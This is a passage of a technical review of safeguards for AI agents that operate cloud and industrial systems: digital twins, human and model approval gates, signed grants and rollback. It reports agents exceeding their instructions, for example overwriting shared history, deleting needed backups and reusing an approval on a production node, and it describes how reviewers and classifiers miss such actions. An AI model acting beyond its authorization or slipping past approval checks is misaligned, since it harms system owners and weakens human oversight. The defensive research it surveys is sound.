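*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compares a digital twin with other ways of checking an agent's action, using a simulated chemical plant that makes acetone. The agent can change settings, reduce production or start a standby pump. An independent safety system, which the agent can't override, stops the plant if a pressure or liquid level crosses a limit. Each of the 20 scenarios contains one to three faults. Without an agent, the safety system stops the plant in 18 scenarios.

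The twin simulates the 30 minutes after each proposed action. It releases an action that fully restores normal operation if there is one, and otherwise the best partial remedy, as long as that is better than doing nothing. The fixed rules check whether the agent cited real evidence, had the authority to act and followed the procedure. A fifth arrangement adds a 30-minute projection to these rules. The second model is the same model that proposed the action, called again.

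The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a stop. In the first series, the agent could decide again every five minutes. In the others, it decided only after particular events, such as a new alarm.

| Check | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Seconds per decision (first series) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 | 21 |
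| Second model | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 | 29 |
| Digital twin | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 167 |
| Fixed rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 42 |
| Fixed rules and projection | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 143 |

The twin clearly helped in only one series. Overall, the plant stopped 43 times in 100 runs with no check, 38 times in 100 with the twin and 32 times in 100 with fixed rules. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so differences of one or two stops mean little. The rules may have helped partly because they required the agent to fill in a structured record, which perhaps guided the smallest model towards a usable command. Without a check, Llama did nothing in four scenarios where it only had to start a standby pump.

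These results are modest for a twin that was an exact copy of the simulated plant. One reason is that a twin can only choose among the actions an agent proposes. In four loss-of-cooling scenarios, the researchers found no single permitted action that would have kept the plant within its limits.

In one scenario, a drum was leaking. Without the twin to check it, the agent lowered the drum's target level. The command was valid, but it drained the drum faster, and the plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes without any agent. With the twin, the agent instead reduced production and the demand for liquid from the drum, which kept the plant running until the leak ended.

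Vyas and Mercangöz didn't measure how often each check admitted harmful actions or refused useful ones, and the closest figures are narrower. The fixed rules let through 8 of 20 deliberately improper proposals. The twin accepted the first proposal in only 3% of GPT-5 nano's repeated decisions, but it required full recovery at that stage, and they didn't count how many of the refused proposals would have helped.

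The leaking drum closely resembles a problem in clouds, where repairing one service can overload another. But the stop counts don't apply to clouds. A chemical plant follows known physical equations, and the researchers could copy its state perfectly. They also paused the plant while the agent and the twin worked. In one scenario, the plant would otherwise have stopped about seven minutes after the fault, so a single 167-second decision would have used more than a third of the available time.

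### A twin without retries approves a harmful restart

Suppose a server can handle 10 requests per second and receives 9.5. An agent proposes a restart that takes the server offline for 20 seconds, during which 190 requests queue up. Once back online, the server can reduce the backlog by 0.5 requests per second, so it should clear in 190 ÷ 0.5 = 380 seconds. A twin that models only arrivals and processing would predict about six slow minutes followed by full recovery, and would approve the restart if the limits allow that.

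Now suppose that users' programs time out after nine seconds and resend the request, up to three times. A request that arrives just as the server returns has 190 others ahead of it, so it waits 19 seconds. By then, its sender has timed out and retried twice. The server still processes the abandoned copies because it has no way to detect that they were abandoned. If every request times out, 9.5 requests per second can turn into 38, almost four times what the server can handle. The queue stays full, and nearly every answer arrives too late to be useful.

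The server and its retry settings come from *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025), which used a burst of traffic instead of a restart. In its simulation, traffic rose to 20 requests per second for 200 seconds and then returned to 9.5, but the queue was still full 600 seconds later. SREGym's agents struggled with this kind of self-sustaining overload.

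Running the faulty twin for longer wouldn't reveal the problem, because a standard queueing model without retries has no state in which the queue stays full while the server can handle more requests than arrive. A model with retries would show the danger and could also be used to test a remedy. When Alvaro and colleagues cut the incoming traffic to eight requests per second after the burst, the server recovered quickly. An agent that knew this could limit traffic before it restarts the server.

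Even a model that includes retries needs accurate numbers. The researchers simplified their simulation into a faster mathematical model, which closely matched the simulation only after they changed the model's timeout from 9 to 10.54 seconds. Retries are also just one cause of such failures. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) describes a common classification with four types, based on whether the initial shock and the feedback that follows each add work or reduce capacity. A twin that models retries perfectly could still miss a failure in which the servers slow down.

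### What is hard to copy in a cloud

A cloud customer can copy its own configuration into a digital twin, but not the provider's internal software, spare capacity or other customers' workloads. The DynamoDB outage began with a conflict between AWS's own programs, which no customer could have copied.

*Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) describes Google's digital twin of Borg, the system that assigns programs to machines in Google's data centres. The twin rebuilds the state of a real cluster from saved files, runs the assignment procedure and calculates how productively the machines would work. Google uses the twin to improve efficiency, not to approve an agent's repairs. Running it takes so much computation that the researchers trained a language model to predict its results.

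Live traffic is hard to reproduce in a twin, even for the owner of the whole system. Engineers can record real requests and replay them, but the replayed requests don't change in response to how the twin behaves. If an action slows the service, for example, the recording won't contain the retries that users' programs would send. The twin also mustn't charge or email customers, so engineers have to replace the outside payment and email services with stand-ins, which may behave differently.

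Copying the data takes time too. At one gigabyte per second, a 10-terabyte database takes almost three hours to copy. The copy also needs the same protection as the original. A company can prepare the twin in advance and update it continuously, but then it pays for a second system that doesn't serve customers.

During an outage, checking an action in a twin may take too long. SRE-Marathon gave its agents 110 seconds per turn, less than OperAItor's twin took for an average decision. The live system also keeps changing while the twin runs, so the software has to confirm just before the write that the conditions for the action still hold.

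### Network operators already test changes on replicas

Some papers from 2026 propose twins as a standard check for automated data centres. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a design in which no action reaches the physical equipment until a twin has checked its effects on power, heat and network delay. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) suggests a similar loop of telemetry, agents and twins. These are designs. The evidence from real operations comes mainly from computer networks, where engineers were testing changes on replicas before language-model agents existed.

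Microsoft built CrystalNet, an emulator that runs network software and configurations on virtual hardware connected like the Azure network. Before Microsoft moved data centres to new regional networks, tests on CrystalNet found more than 50 bugs, several of which could have caused an outage, according to Data Center Knowledge.

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has published a longer record. *Crescent* (Gao, Abhashkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a replica that runs the switch manufacturers' own software in containers. This matters because 30% of the incidents caused by network changes involved behaviour specific to one manufacturer, and a model built from the documentation would have missed much of that behaviour because it was undocumented. Each emulated switch needs 1 to 16 gigabytes of memory, so ByteDance copies all the core switches but only a sample of the others, less than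 2% of its devices in total.

Incidents per thousand network changes fell steadily after ByteDance introduced Crescent in 2020, and fell further after it made Crescent mandatory for critical changes in mid-2022. This is the best evidence that testing on a replica prevents damage in production, but it isn't a controlled experiment, so other improvements over those years may have contributed. Crescent misses congestion, delays, uneven traffic and hardware faults, many of which matter to a cloud agent.

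The replica's emulated switches once sent log messages to the production log collector, which couldn't distinguish them from real switches' messages and reported many broken links. ByteDance's engineers spent a lot of effort finding the cause. An operations agent responding to those reports might have started repairing healthy equipment.

Aether, from Cisco and the Swiss telecoms company Swisscom, combines a network twin with agents. Telemetry keeps the twin's map of the network up to date. When somebody proposes a change, agents based on GPT-4o plan tests and run them on a copy of the map with the change applied, using existing programs that calculate routes or simulate traffic. In *Aether*, Auge, Betts and colleagues (2026) tested the system on eight kinds of change, each in a correct and a faulty version.

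Aether blocked 94% of the faulty changes and took an average of 223 seconds per check. But only 64% of the changes it blocked were faulty. Since the test contained as many correct changes as faulty ones, Aether must have blocked roughly half of the correct ones too. Many of these false alarms came from tests that needed data missing from the map. Counting only the test aimed at the main fault raises the share of blocked changes that were faulty to 89%, but an operator wouldn't know in advance which test that is.

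For a planned network change, a false alarm takes up some of an engineer's time, and Aether leaves the final decision to a person anyway. During an outage, blocking half of the correct repairs would leave users waiting longer for service to return.

A smaller twin may be more practical for urgent repairs. At a large cloud company, Alvaro and colleagues found that models with at most three servers and queues could reproduce many self-sustaining overloads. Mapping where such a model gets stuck in overload takes milliseconds, while a realistic load test can take a day or more to set up and run. A company could therefore prepare small models of the overloads it fears most and use them to check restarts and traffic drains.

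The twin's prediction is also useful after the action starts. Vyas and colleagues recommend comparing it with the live system's behaviour during slow changes. If the twin predicted a shrinking queue but the real queue is growing, the agent should stop making changes and alert an engineer, because the twin is missing something.

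## Does approval by a person or a second model stop wrong actions?

A dry run or a digital twin predicts what an action will do, but doesn't decide whether it should run. An approval gate holds the action until a person, another model or a rule allows it. This prevents harm only if the approver recognises a harmful action and the action that runs is the one they approved.

### What an approver needs to see

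Suppose an agent asks to run `az vm deallocate` on a production machine. The command gives the operation and the target, but to judge the request, an engineer also needs the evidence for the action and how old that evidence is. In Microsoft's case, the prompt would have had to show that the agent had finished only three of its five safety checks before the logging service failed. The engineer also needs the predicted effect, such as which services would lose the machine. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that prompts also show whether an action can be undone.

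Many approval prompts show little more than the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py` allows any code in that script to run.

One remedy is to run the command in a sandbox first and show the approver what changed. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested this with a model as the approver. In one case, a user asked for a database migration, and the migration program also dropped three tables. Claude Code's automatic reviewer allowed the command. The sandbox report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was reason enough to block the command. The reports were typically under one kilobyte, and reading them didn't slow the approver down.

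Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the content of an approval prompt affects people's decisions. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and showed each volunteer one of four kinds of prompt. In one harmful request, the user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent had copied the raw invoice rows into the attachment. The tool and the recipient were both permitted, so the problem was visible only in the earlier steps.

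| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

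Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, since each group had only 20 people. Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. They were reviewing office tasks, not cloud changes, but they saw far more harmful requests than an engineer would, which probably kept them more alert.

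### Microsoft's boundary for production

Microsoft's production rule for Azure SRE Agent allows reads, requires approval for writes and blocks deletes. The rule is easy to enforce and doesn't depend on a model's judgment. But Microsoft objects that it "treats every change alike", so restarting a test machine needs the same approval as draining a critical node.

Approving a whole plan at once would mean fewer requests, but an agent can change its plan after any step, and nobody would check what it did after the approval. Approving every step avoids that problem but gives engineers a long series of requests, most of them for harmless actions.

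### People miss most dangerous commands in a long series

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That pattern fits fatigue, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared.

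Anthropic published these figures to promote an automatic alternative, and the testers weren't working on their own systems, so they had little to lose. An on-call engineer would probably do better than 13.6%. But the test commands were obviously dangerous, while many harmful changes to production look routine.

People also approved wrong actions in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which studied 113 participants from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of those seven.

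Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which mostly postponed the decision. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond its instructions. People in every group still reported feeling in control. An operations team that requires approval for production changes faces the same problem, because the rule works only as well as the approver judges each change.

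Hossain and colleagues cite a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which an interface helped people find errors in agents' records faster but also increased their false confidence.

None of these experiments tested on-call engineers reviewing changes to a system they know, so how often such engineers would catch a wrong action is unknown. Past approvals are a risky way to estimate this. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. If engineers have approved an agent's last 500 requests, that may not show that the agent is safe to act alone. Google's test avoids this problem because it uses incidents with a verified answer.

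### What an approval rate hides

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes and 10 of them are harmful. A reviewer who catches 80% of the harmful changes lets two through, while a tired reviewer who catches 30% lets seven through.

If neither reviewer rejects any safe changes, the first approves 99.2% of the 1,000 changes and the second approves 99.7%. These rates are almost identical, although the second reviewer lets through three and a half times as many harmful changes. Anthropic's 97% approval rate therefore doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands were probably safe. To find out how good its reviewers are, a company has to insert harmful requests that can't run and count how many the reviewers stop.

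Careful review also takes time. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision time with the best prompt was 33 seconds. At that rate, 1,000 decisions take about nine hours. Few teams can spare that much time, and decisions during an outage can't wait that long.

### One model reviewing another

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a second model, called a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, it examines the action again, this time with written reasoning. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks a person.

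The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and withholds tool output because it may contain planted instructions. This makes the classifier harder to manipulate but leaves it unable to check facts. In the Azure case, it could have seen which safety checks the agent ran, but not whether they passed. The reviewer in OpenAI's Codex also reads shortened tool output and can run read-only queries, according to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026).

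Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands shown to the testers, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so requiring a person's approval as well would still have let 110 through.

The classifier does worse when the danger is less obvious. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asked Claude to "clean up the PR" hadn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. The same version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

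AmPermBench is a harder test of 128 deliberately vague tasks, including restarting services and cancelling jobs. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the results for auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of 142 actions that should have been blocked, 115 (81%) went ahead. The reported rates imply that 51 of those 115 never reached the classifier, probably because auto mode allows some actions, such as editing a project's files, without review. The classifier missed 70% of the bad actions it reviewed and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

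Requests during an incident are often just as vague. An engineer might write "restart the stuck service" without naming the service or saying what else the agent is allowed to touch. Stating more clearly what the agent is allowed to do should help both people and models review its actions.

OpenAI reports that Codex sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with its automatic reviewer, which approves around 99% of the actions it examines. As explained above, that approval rate does not measure how many harmful actions the reviewer catches.

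According to Anthropic, auto mode also stopped Claude from mistakenly killing processes across about 2,000 pods and deleting training jobs that were using hundreds of GPUs. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Asking a person only when the risk is high

A company can combine the two approaches by letting software approve routine changes and having people review risky ones. The separate guard that Microsoft is building scores each action by its operation, target and evidence. Evidence counts for more if it is current and a second source supports it. Low-risk actions with good evidence go ahead, while actions on critical machines or with missing evidence wait for a person's approval. A guard that worked as intended would have held the shutdown of the Azure machine, because two checks had no result. Microsoft hasn't published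 any tests of the guard.

Google's gateway, Actus, already does something similar when it holds a risky plan for an engineer, which lowers that one request from L3 to L2. The risk assessment takes into account current rollouts, other incidents, the time of day and the service's error budget, which is how much it can fail before missing its reliability target. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how often Actus holds a plan.

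The benefit depends on how well the score separates harmful changes from safe ones. If the software sends a share *s* of the harmful changes to a person, and the person catches a share *c* of those, the share stopped is *s* × *c*. Suppose the software selects 100 of the 1,000 changes above, including eight of the ten harmful ones. A reviewer with only 100 requests might stay alert enough to catch 80% of the harmful changes among them. About 6.4 harmful changes would be stopped and 3.6 would get through, compared with seven getting through when a tired reviewer reads everything.

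With these catch rates, the selective approach is better if the score flags more than 37.5% of the harmful changes (30% ÷ 80%). However, a harmful change with a low score runs without anyone looking at it, so the score needs testing against harmful changes that look routine, not just obvious ones such as deleting a database.

### Several models voting on a change

He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, propose a panel of models instead of a single reviewer. One of their examples is an agent that has to free disk space and finds a folder named `/backups/active/`. It takes "active" to mean backups still being written, when in fact these are the only copies from which the database could be restored. The agent has permission to delete them, and the command is valid. The proposed system, SQA, would handle the request as follows:

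1. The agent submits the exact change, the conditions that must hold afterwards and the evidence it collected.
2. Software scores the risk and selects two, four or seven reviewers. They come from different model families and have different roles, such as security auditor or backup specialist.
3. Each reviewer reads the proposal, the evidence and a snapshot of the system. It has no access to production and returns a signed vote that is valid only for this proposal.
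4. Software weights the votes by each reviewer's past reliability. Riskier changes need a higher total, and a confident rejection from a critical specialist blocks the change outright.
5. A gate verifies the votes, confirms that no other change to the same resources has happened since, and carries out the action.

The risk score is based on the largest danger rather than the average. Let *B* be the blast radius, *P* the privilege level the action needs, *I* how irreversible it is, *D* the sensitivity of the data and *U* the uncertainty in the evidence, each between 0 and 1. Without its two adjustable weights, the base risk is *R*₀ = max(*B* × *P*, *I*, *D*). The full score is *R* = 1 − (1 − *R*₀)(1 − *ηU*), where *η* sets how much uncertainty raises the score.

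Deleting the only backup has *I* = 1, so it gets the maximum score whatever the other values are. A routine restart might have a base risk of 0.1. If the evidence is complete, its score stays at 0.1. If the evidence is as poor as possible and *η* is 0.5, the score rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the restart needs a larger panel.

He and Yu wrote 500 scenarios involving Kubernetes, databases and access rules. They used 100 to calibrate the system and reported results for 120 harmful and 250 safe changes, each reviewed five times.

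| Method | Harmful changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent reviews its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| SQA | 0.3% | 3.1% |

SQA approved roughly two of the 600 harmful proposals. The median review took between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk, and high-risk reviews cost about eight cents each. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, these rates would stop practically all ten harmful changes but also reject about 31 safe ones. During an outage, someone would have to sort out those mistaken rejections quickly.

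The 0.3% is probably too optimistic for production. He and Yu generated the scenarios from templates and decided themselves which were harmful. They also left out 40 ambiguous scenarios, and Anthropic's classifier did worst on vague cases. They didn't test human reviewers, and assumed that approval by a person takes a median of 12 minutes.

### Reviewers can share an error

If three reviewers each miss 20% of harmful changes and their errors are independent, 0.8% of harmful changes (0.2³) will get past all three. If they always make the same errors, 20% will get past, because the second and third reviewers catch nothing the first one missed.

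Models trained on similar data are likely to fall between these extremes. Software written by people has the same problem. He and Yu cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separate teams' versions of the same program still tended to fail on the same inputs.

To see how much shared errors matter, He and Yu simulated different levels of correlation between the reviewers' mistakes. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means the reviewers fail together.

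| Correlation | Harmful changes approved by SQA | Harmful changes approved by copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 13.6% |
| 0.75 | 2.6% | 18.8% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 21.0% |

In the main test, several copies of one model did no better than an agent checking its own work. This may be partly because the copies all used a small, fast model. The reviewers' roles mattered too. When He and Yu replaced the specialist roles with generic ones, the panel approved 14.8% of harmful changes and rejected 15.1% of safe ones.

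Different models can make the same mistake if they read the same false evidence. SQA's reviewers get their snapshot of the system from trusted software rather than from the agent, which helps if the agent misunderstood a log. But if the snapshot itself is wrong or leaves out the backup's purpose, a panel of seven may agree on the wrong answer. He and Yu recognise this risk but didn't test it by altering the evidence.

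### The action that runs may not be the one approved

Even a correct approval can fail to protect production if something changes afterwards. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes three ways this can happen. An agent with approval to drain a test node may use that approval on a production database node. Two copies of a task may use the same approval at the same moment, and both may pass the check. Or the agent may repeat a request whose reply was lost.

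KedgeFlow is a set of rules for the software between approval and execution, with a working prototype. After approval, a trusted service issues a signed grant that specifies the action, the target, the exact settings and the version of the resource that the agent expects to find. A machine deleted and recreated under the same name counts as a different target. The agent holds the grant but not the cloud credential needed to make the change.

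When the agent presents the grant, a gateway compares it with the request. If they match, the gateway records in a shared database that the approval has been used, in a single step that only one request can complete. It then obtains a credential, checks that the policy hasn't changed and sends the request. If the target system can, it also checks the resource's version as it makes the change.

KedgeFlow guarantees that each approval can be claimed only once and that every request the gateway sends matches a valid approval, even if an attacker controls the agent. These guarantees hold if the shared database and the issuing service work correctly and no other route to the target exists. KedgeFlow doesn't guarantee that the change happens exactly once, because the network may deliver a request twice or not at all.

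If a reply is lost, the gateway can't determine whether the change happened. KedgeFlow records the outcome as unknown and keeps the approval marked as used, so the agent can't retry the action with it. Another program can query the target to find out what happened, but it never repeats the action. This prevents a duplicate change but causes a delay if the first request never arrived. Before anyone issues a new approval, they need reliable evidence that the first request had no effect and won't take effect late.

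The prototype passed all 58 of its tests. In one series, programs made 6,560 attempts to claim 82 approvals, and exactly 82 succeeded. In another test, 32 simultaneous requests with the same approval produced only one change. The gateway refused each time He and Yu altered the target or settings after approval, forged an approval, or called the gateway without a grant. When they made the target carry out a change but return an error, the gateway recorded the outcome as unknown and refused a second attempt.

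He and Yu ran all of these tests on one computer with a simulated target, and they didn't crash the database or connect a real cloud service. The tests therefore show that the rules work as designed, but not how well they would work in a real cloud. The prototype also can't coordinate separate approvals, so it may allow two conflicting drains, which Google's gateway checks for.

In one test, He and Yu deliberately gave the system a policy that was too permissive. Under that policy, the system approved a harmful drain, and the gateway carried it out as approved.

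## Can a wrong action be undone?

If a harmful action gets past every check, an operator can still try to reverse it. An agent that can reverse its own mistakes can also try a different repair when the first one fails. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built their agent around this idea, which Clark and colleagues credit for Stratus's high repair rate in SREGym. Stratus follows a rule meant to keep it from leaving a system worse than it found it. Chen, Pan and colleagues prove that the rule works under certain assumptions, but production systems often break them.

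### How Stratus repairs and undoes

Stratus has four agents. A detection agent looks for failures and a diagnosis agent looks for their cause, both with read-only access. A mitigation agent plans and carries out a repair, and an undo agent reverses the repair if it fails. Ordinary code selects which agent runs next using a state machine, a fixed map of the permitted steps, so the language models can't start a new repair while an undo is in progress.

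For each write, Stratus puts the action and the recorded state of the affected resource on a stack. The undo agent works through the stack, starting with the latest entry. On Kubernetes, restoring a resource's old declaration is often enough to undo a change.

Stratus rejects any command it cannot undo. For example, it blocks deleting a namespace, and it can turn a file deletion into a move to a backup volume. It also blocks interactive sessions and chained commands, which are hard to check for safety.

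### Transactional no-regression

Chen and colleagues call their rule transactional no-regression. They borrow the term "transaction" from databases, where it means a group of steps that either all take effect or none do. In Stratus, each transaction is a repair plan of at most 20 commands.

The rule needs a measure of how badly the system is doing. For a state *s*, the severity is

*μ*(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|

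Here |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| is the number of broken service-level agreements (promises to customers about things like response time), and |*L*| is the number of unhealthy machines. The positive weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ set how much each counts. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite.

Each transaction has three steps:

1. Stratus records the current state, *s*_pre.
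2. The mitigation agent runs its commands, which leave the system in a new state, *s*_post.
3. Stratus keeps the changes if the system is still running and *μ*(*s*_post) ≤ *μ*(*s*_pre). Otherwise, the undo agent restores *s*_pre.

Stratus guarantees that *μ*(*s*) ≤ *b* for every state *s* outside a transaction, where *b* is the severity when it first detected the failure. After each attempted repair, the system is no worse than it was at the start, as far as the severity measure can show. It may be no better, because the rule also keeps changes that leave the severity the same.

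Chen and colleagues make three assumptions:

- Only one agent can write at a time, and nothing else changes the relevant state meanwhile. Stratus uses a lock for this.
- Undo is faithful, meaning that it restores *s*_pre exactly.
- Each transaction has a limited number of commands.

Severity starts at *b*. Suppose it is at most *b* before a given step. If an agent only reads, the state stays the same. If Stratus keeps a repair, severity has not risen. If Stratus undoes the repair, the system returns to a state whose severity was at most *b*. No sequence of these steps can therefore end above *b*. The proof doesn't depend on the exact limit of 20 commands, which only restricts how much an agent can do before Stratus checks the result.

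### From three failing services to five

Suppose three failing services each set off one alert with a weight of 1, and nothing else counts towards the severity. The severity is then 3. The mitigation agent suspects that a timeout is too short and changes it in a configuration file that many services share. Two more services fail, so the severity rises to 5.

Since 5 is greater than 3, the undo agent restores the old file, and the system returns to three failing services. The mitigation agent then tries another explanation and corrects a wrong port number. Two services recover, the severity falls to 1, and Stratus keeps the change. The next transaction starts from 1, so Stratus will undo it if the severity ends at 2 or more.

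Without the undo, the second repair would have started with five failing services and a bad timeout. Setting the correct port number would not have fixed the two new failures, and the agent might have concluded that the port was not the problem.

### Where the guarantee ends

The rule protects only against harm that the severity measure counts. If a repair corrupts customers' invoices without setting off an alert, Stratus keeps it. The weights can also hide harm. If one broken service-level agreement counts as much as three alerts, a repair that clears four alerts but breaks one agreement lowers the severity by 1, although customers may be worse off.

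In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a service was running the wrong program file. Every pod looked healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. Stratus detected the problem because it checks test requests as well as alerts and pods before it declares a repair finished.

Some harm appears only after the check. In Incident-Arena, Fu and colleagues found 782 failed runs in which a repair was in place when the agent finished but stopped working after a restart or when the fault was triggered again. Stratus could keep such a repair because severity would be low when it checked.

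The guarantee also doesn't cover what users experience during a transaction. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a bad software image raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, before the undo returns it to 15. They describe the visible severity as a constant 15, meaning the severity visible to Stratus's other agents. Users still experience the worse outage, and the limit on commands doesn't limit how long it lasts.

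Actions that affect data are the hardest to undo exactly. Kubernetes can replace a pod but not files kept only on the pod's temporary disk. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* warns that restarting a service that stores data can corrupt work in progress. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rollback may not be enough for application data and outside systems.

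The lock covers only Stratus's own agents. Engineers, release tools and programs that adjust capacity can still make changes while an agent holds it. The proof also assumes that the system stays the same while agents only read, but in production the severity can rise without any action by an agent. If an unrelated fault begins during a good repair, Stratus may undo the repair.

### Undo raised the repair rate on one benchmark

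Chen and colleagues tested Stratus with GPT-4o on the repair problems in AIOpsLab and ITBench. They then tested one version without undo and another that allowed only one attempt.

| Version | AIOpsLab problems repaired | ITBench problems repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Full Stratus | 9 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 2 of 18 |

With the same model, the best competing agent repaired 6 of the 13 AIOpsLab problems, and ITBench's own agent had a success rate of 9.2%. Stratus averaged 812 seconds per AIOpsLab problem, compared with 223 for that competitor, because it retried at least once in more than 80% of the problems. Undo also didn't make up for a weak model, as Stratus repaired only 3 of the 13 problems with GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.3.

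On AIOpsLab, retrying helped little unless Stratus first restored the system's original state. Stratus repaired nine of the 13 problems when it did this and three when it only retried. That difference is large, but its exact size is uncertain with so few problems. On ITBench, undo made no difference. Many of its problems can be fixed by restarting a pod, which leaves little configuration to restore.

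These results measure how many problems were repaired, not how much damage was prevented. Chen and colleagues write that agents without undo can leave a system worse than before, but they don't report how often this happened or how bad it was. Their rule does protect against side effects that set off no alert, as they suggest, but only when a repair fails and is undone. If Stratus keeps the repair, the side effects remain too.

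Bindschaedler (2026), in *Rebooting Microreboot*, counted an action as harmful if it made response times or errors more than 10% worse for over 30 seconds. GPT-4 agents with unrestricted commands caused harm in 90% of 30 live test incidents. Agents limited to seven types of action, such as restarting, draining and scaling, caused none in 90 incidents. These tests used small applications with light traffic. Bindschaedler's software can also reverse a failed plan, but the paper doesn't report how often it had to, so the result supports limiting an agent's actions more than undoing them.

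### Four degrees of reversal

Operators can sort actions by what it takes to reverse them and what remains afterwards.

| Way back | Example | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Exact undo | Putting back the old memory limit | Requests that failed in the meantime |
| Compensating action | Creating a new machine to replace a deleted one that held no data | The old machine's identity, and perhaps its address |
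| Restoring a backup | Recovering a deleted database | Data written since the backup |
| None | Customer data sent to an outside company | Secrecy |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for an exact undo. A full record of the earlier state must exist. The agent must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. Outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet the first condition but is useless for recovery if the agent can't write the old values back.

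Deciding which actions meet these conditions is difficult. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 that do more than read, they put 115 in the strictest class, which includes tools that send content to outsiders. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI model's help, only 75 matched the original, and most of the others were stricter. These ratings are drafts, but they show that labeling a tool doesn't adequately replace testing whether its actions can be undone.

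Such a test can find gaps in the official instructions. When Waghmare and Sufi reversed a Git commit by the documented method, the method did not restore the record of an unfinished merge. In a SQLite database, deleting a newly created table left behind an internal table that hadn't existed before.

A compensating action needs the same testing. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* points out that a model asked to find the right compensating action may invent a wrong one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* proposes that the policy that permits an action should also specify its compensation. This seems safer because engineers can test the compensation before an incident. If the compensation still fails when needed, Bindschaedler's software alerts an operator instead of trying to compensate for that failure.

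Rolling back an agent's own state can cause new damage if its effects on outside systems aren't rolled back too. An agent that sends a payment, crashes and restarts from a state saved before the payment may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that the agent may word the second request slightly differently, so the receiver treats it as new. In a stress test in *Atomix* (2026), a method that restored a saved state and replayed the steps repeated an irreversible confirmation. 25% of its runs ended cleanly, compared with 65% for Atomix's full transactional method.

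Many agent systems have no rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### Backups that the agent can't delete

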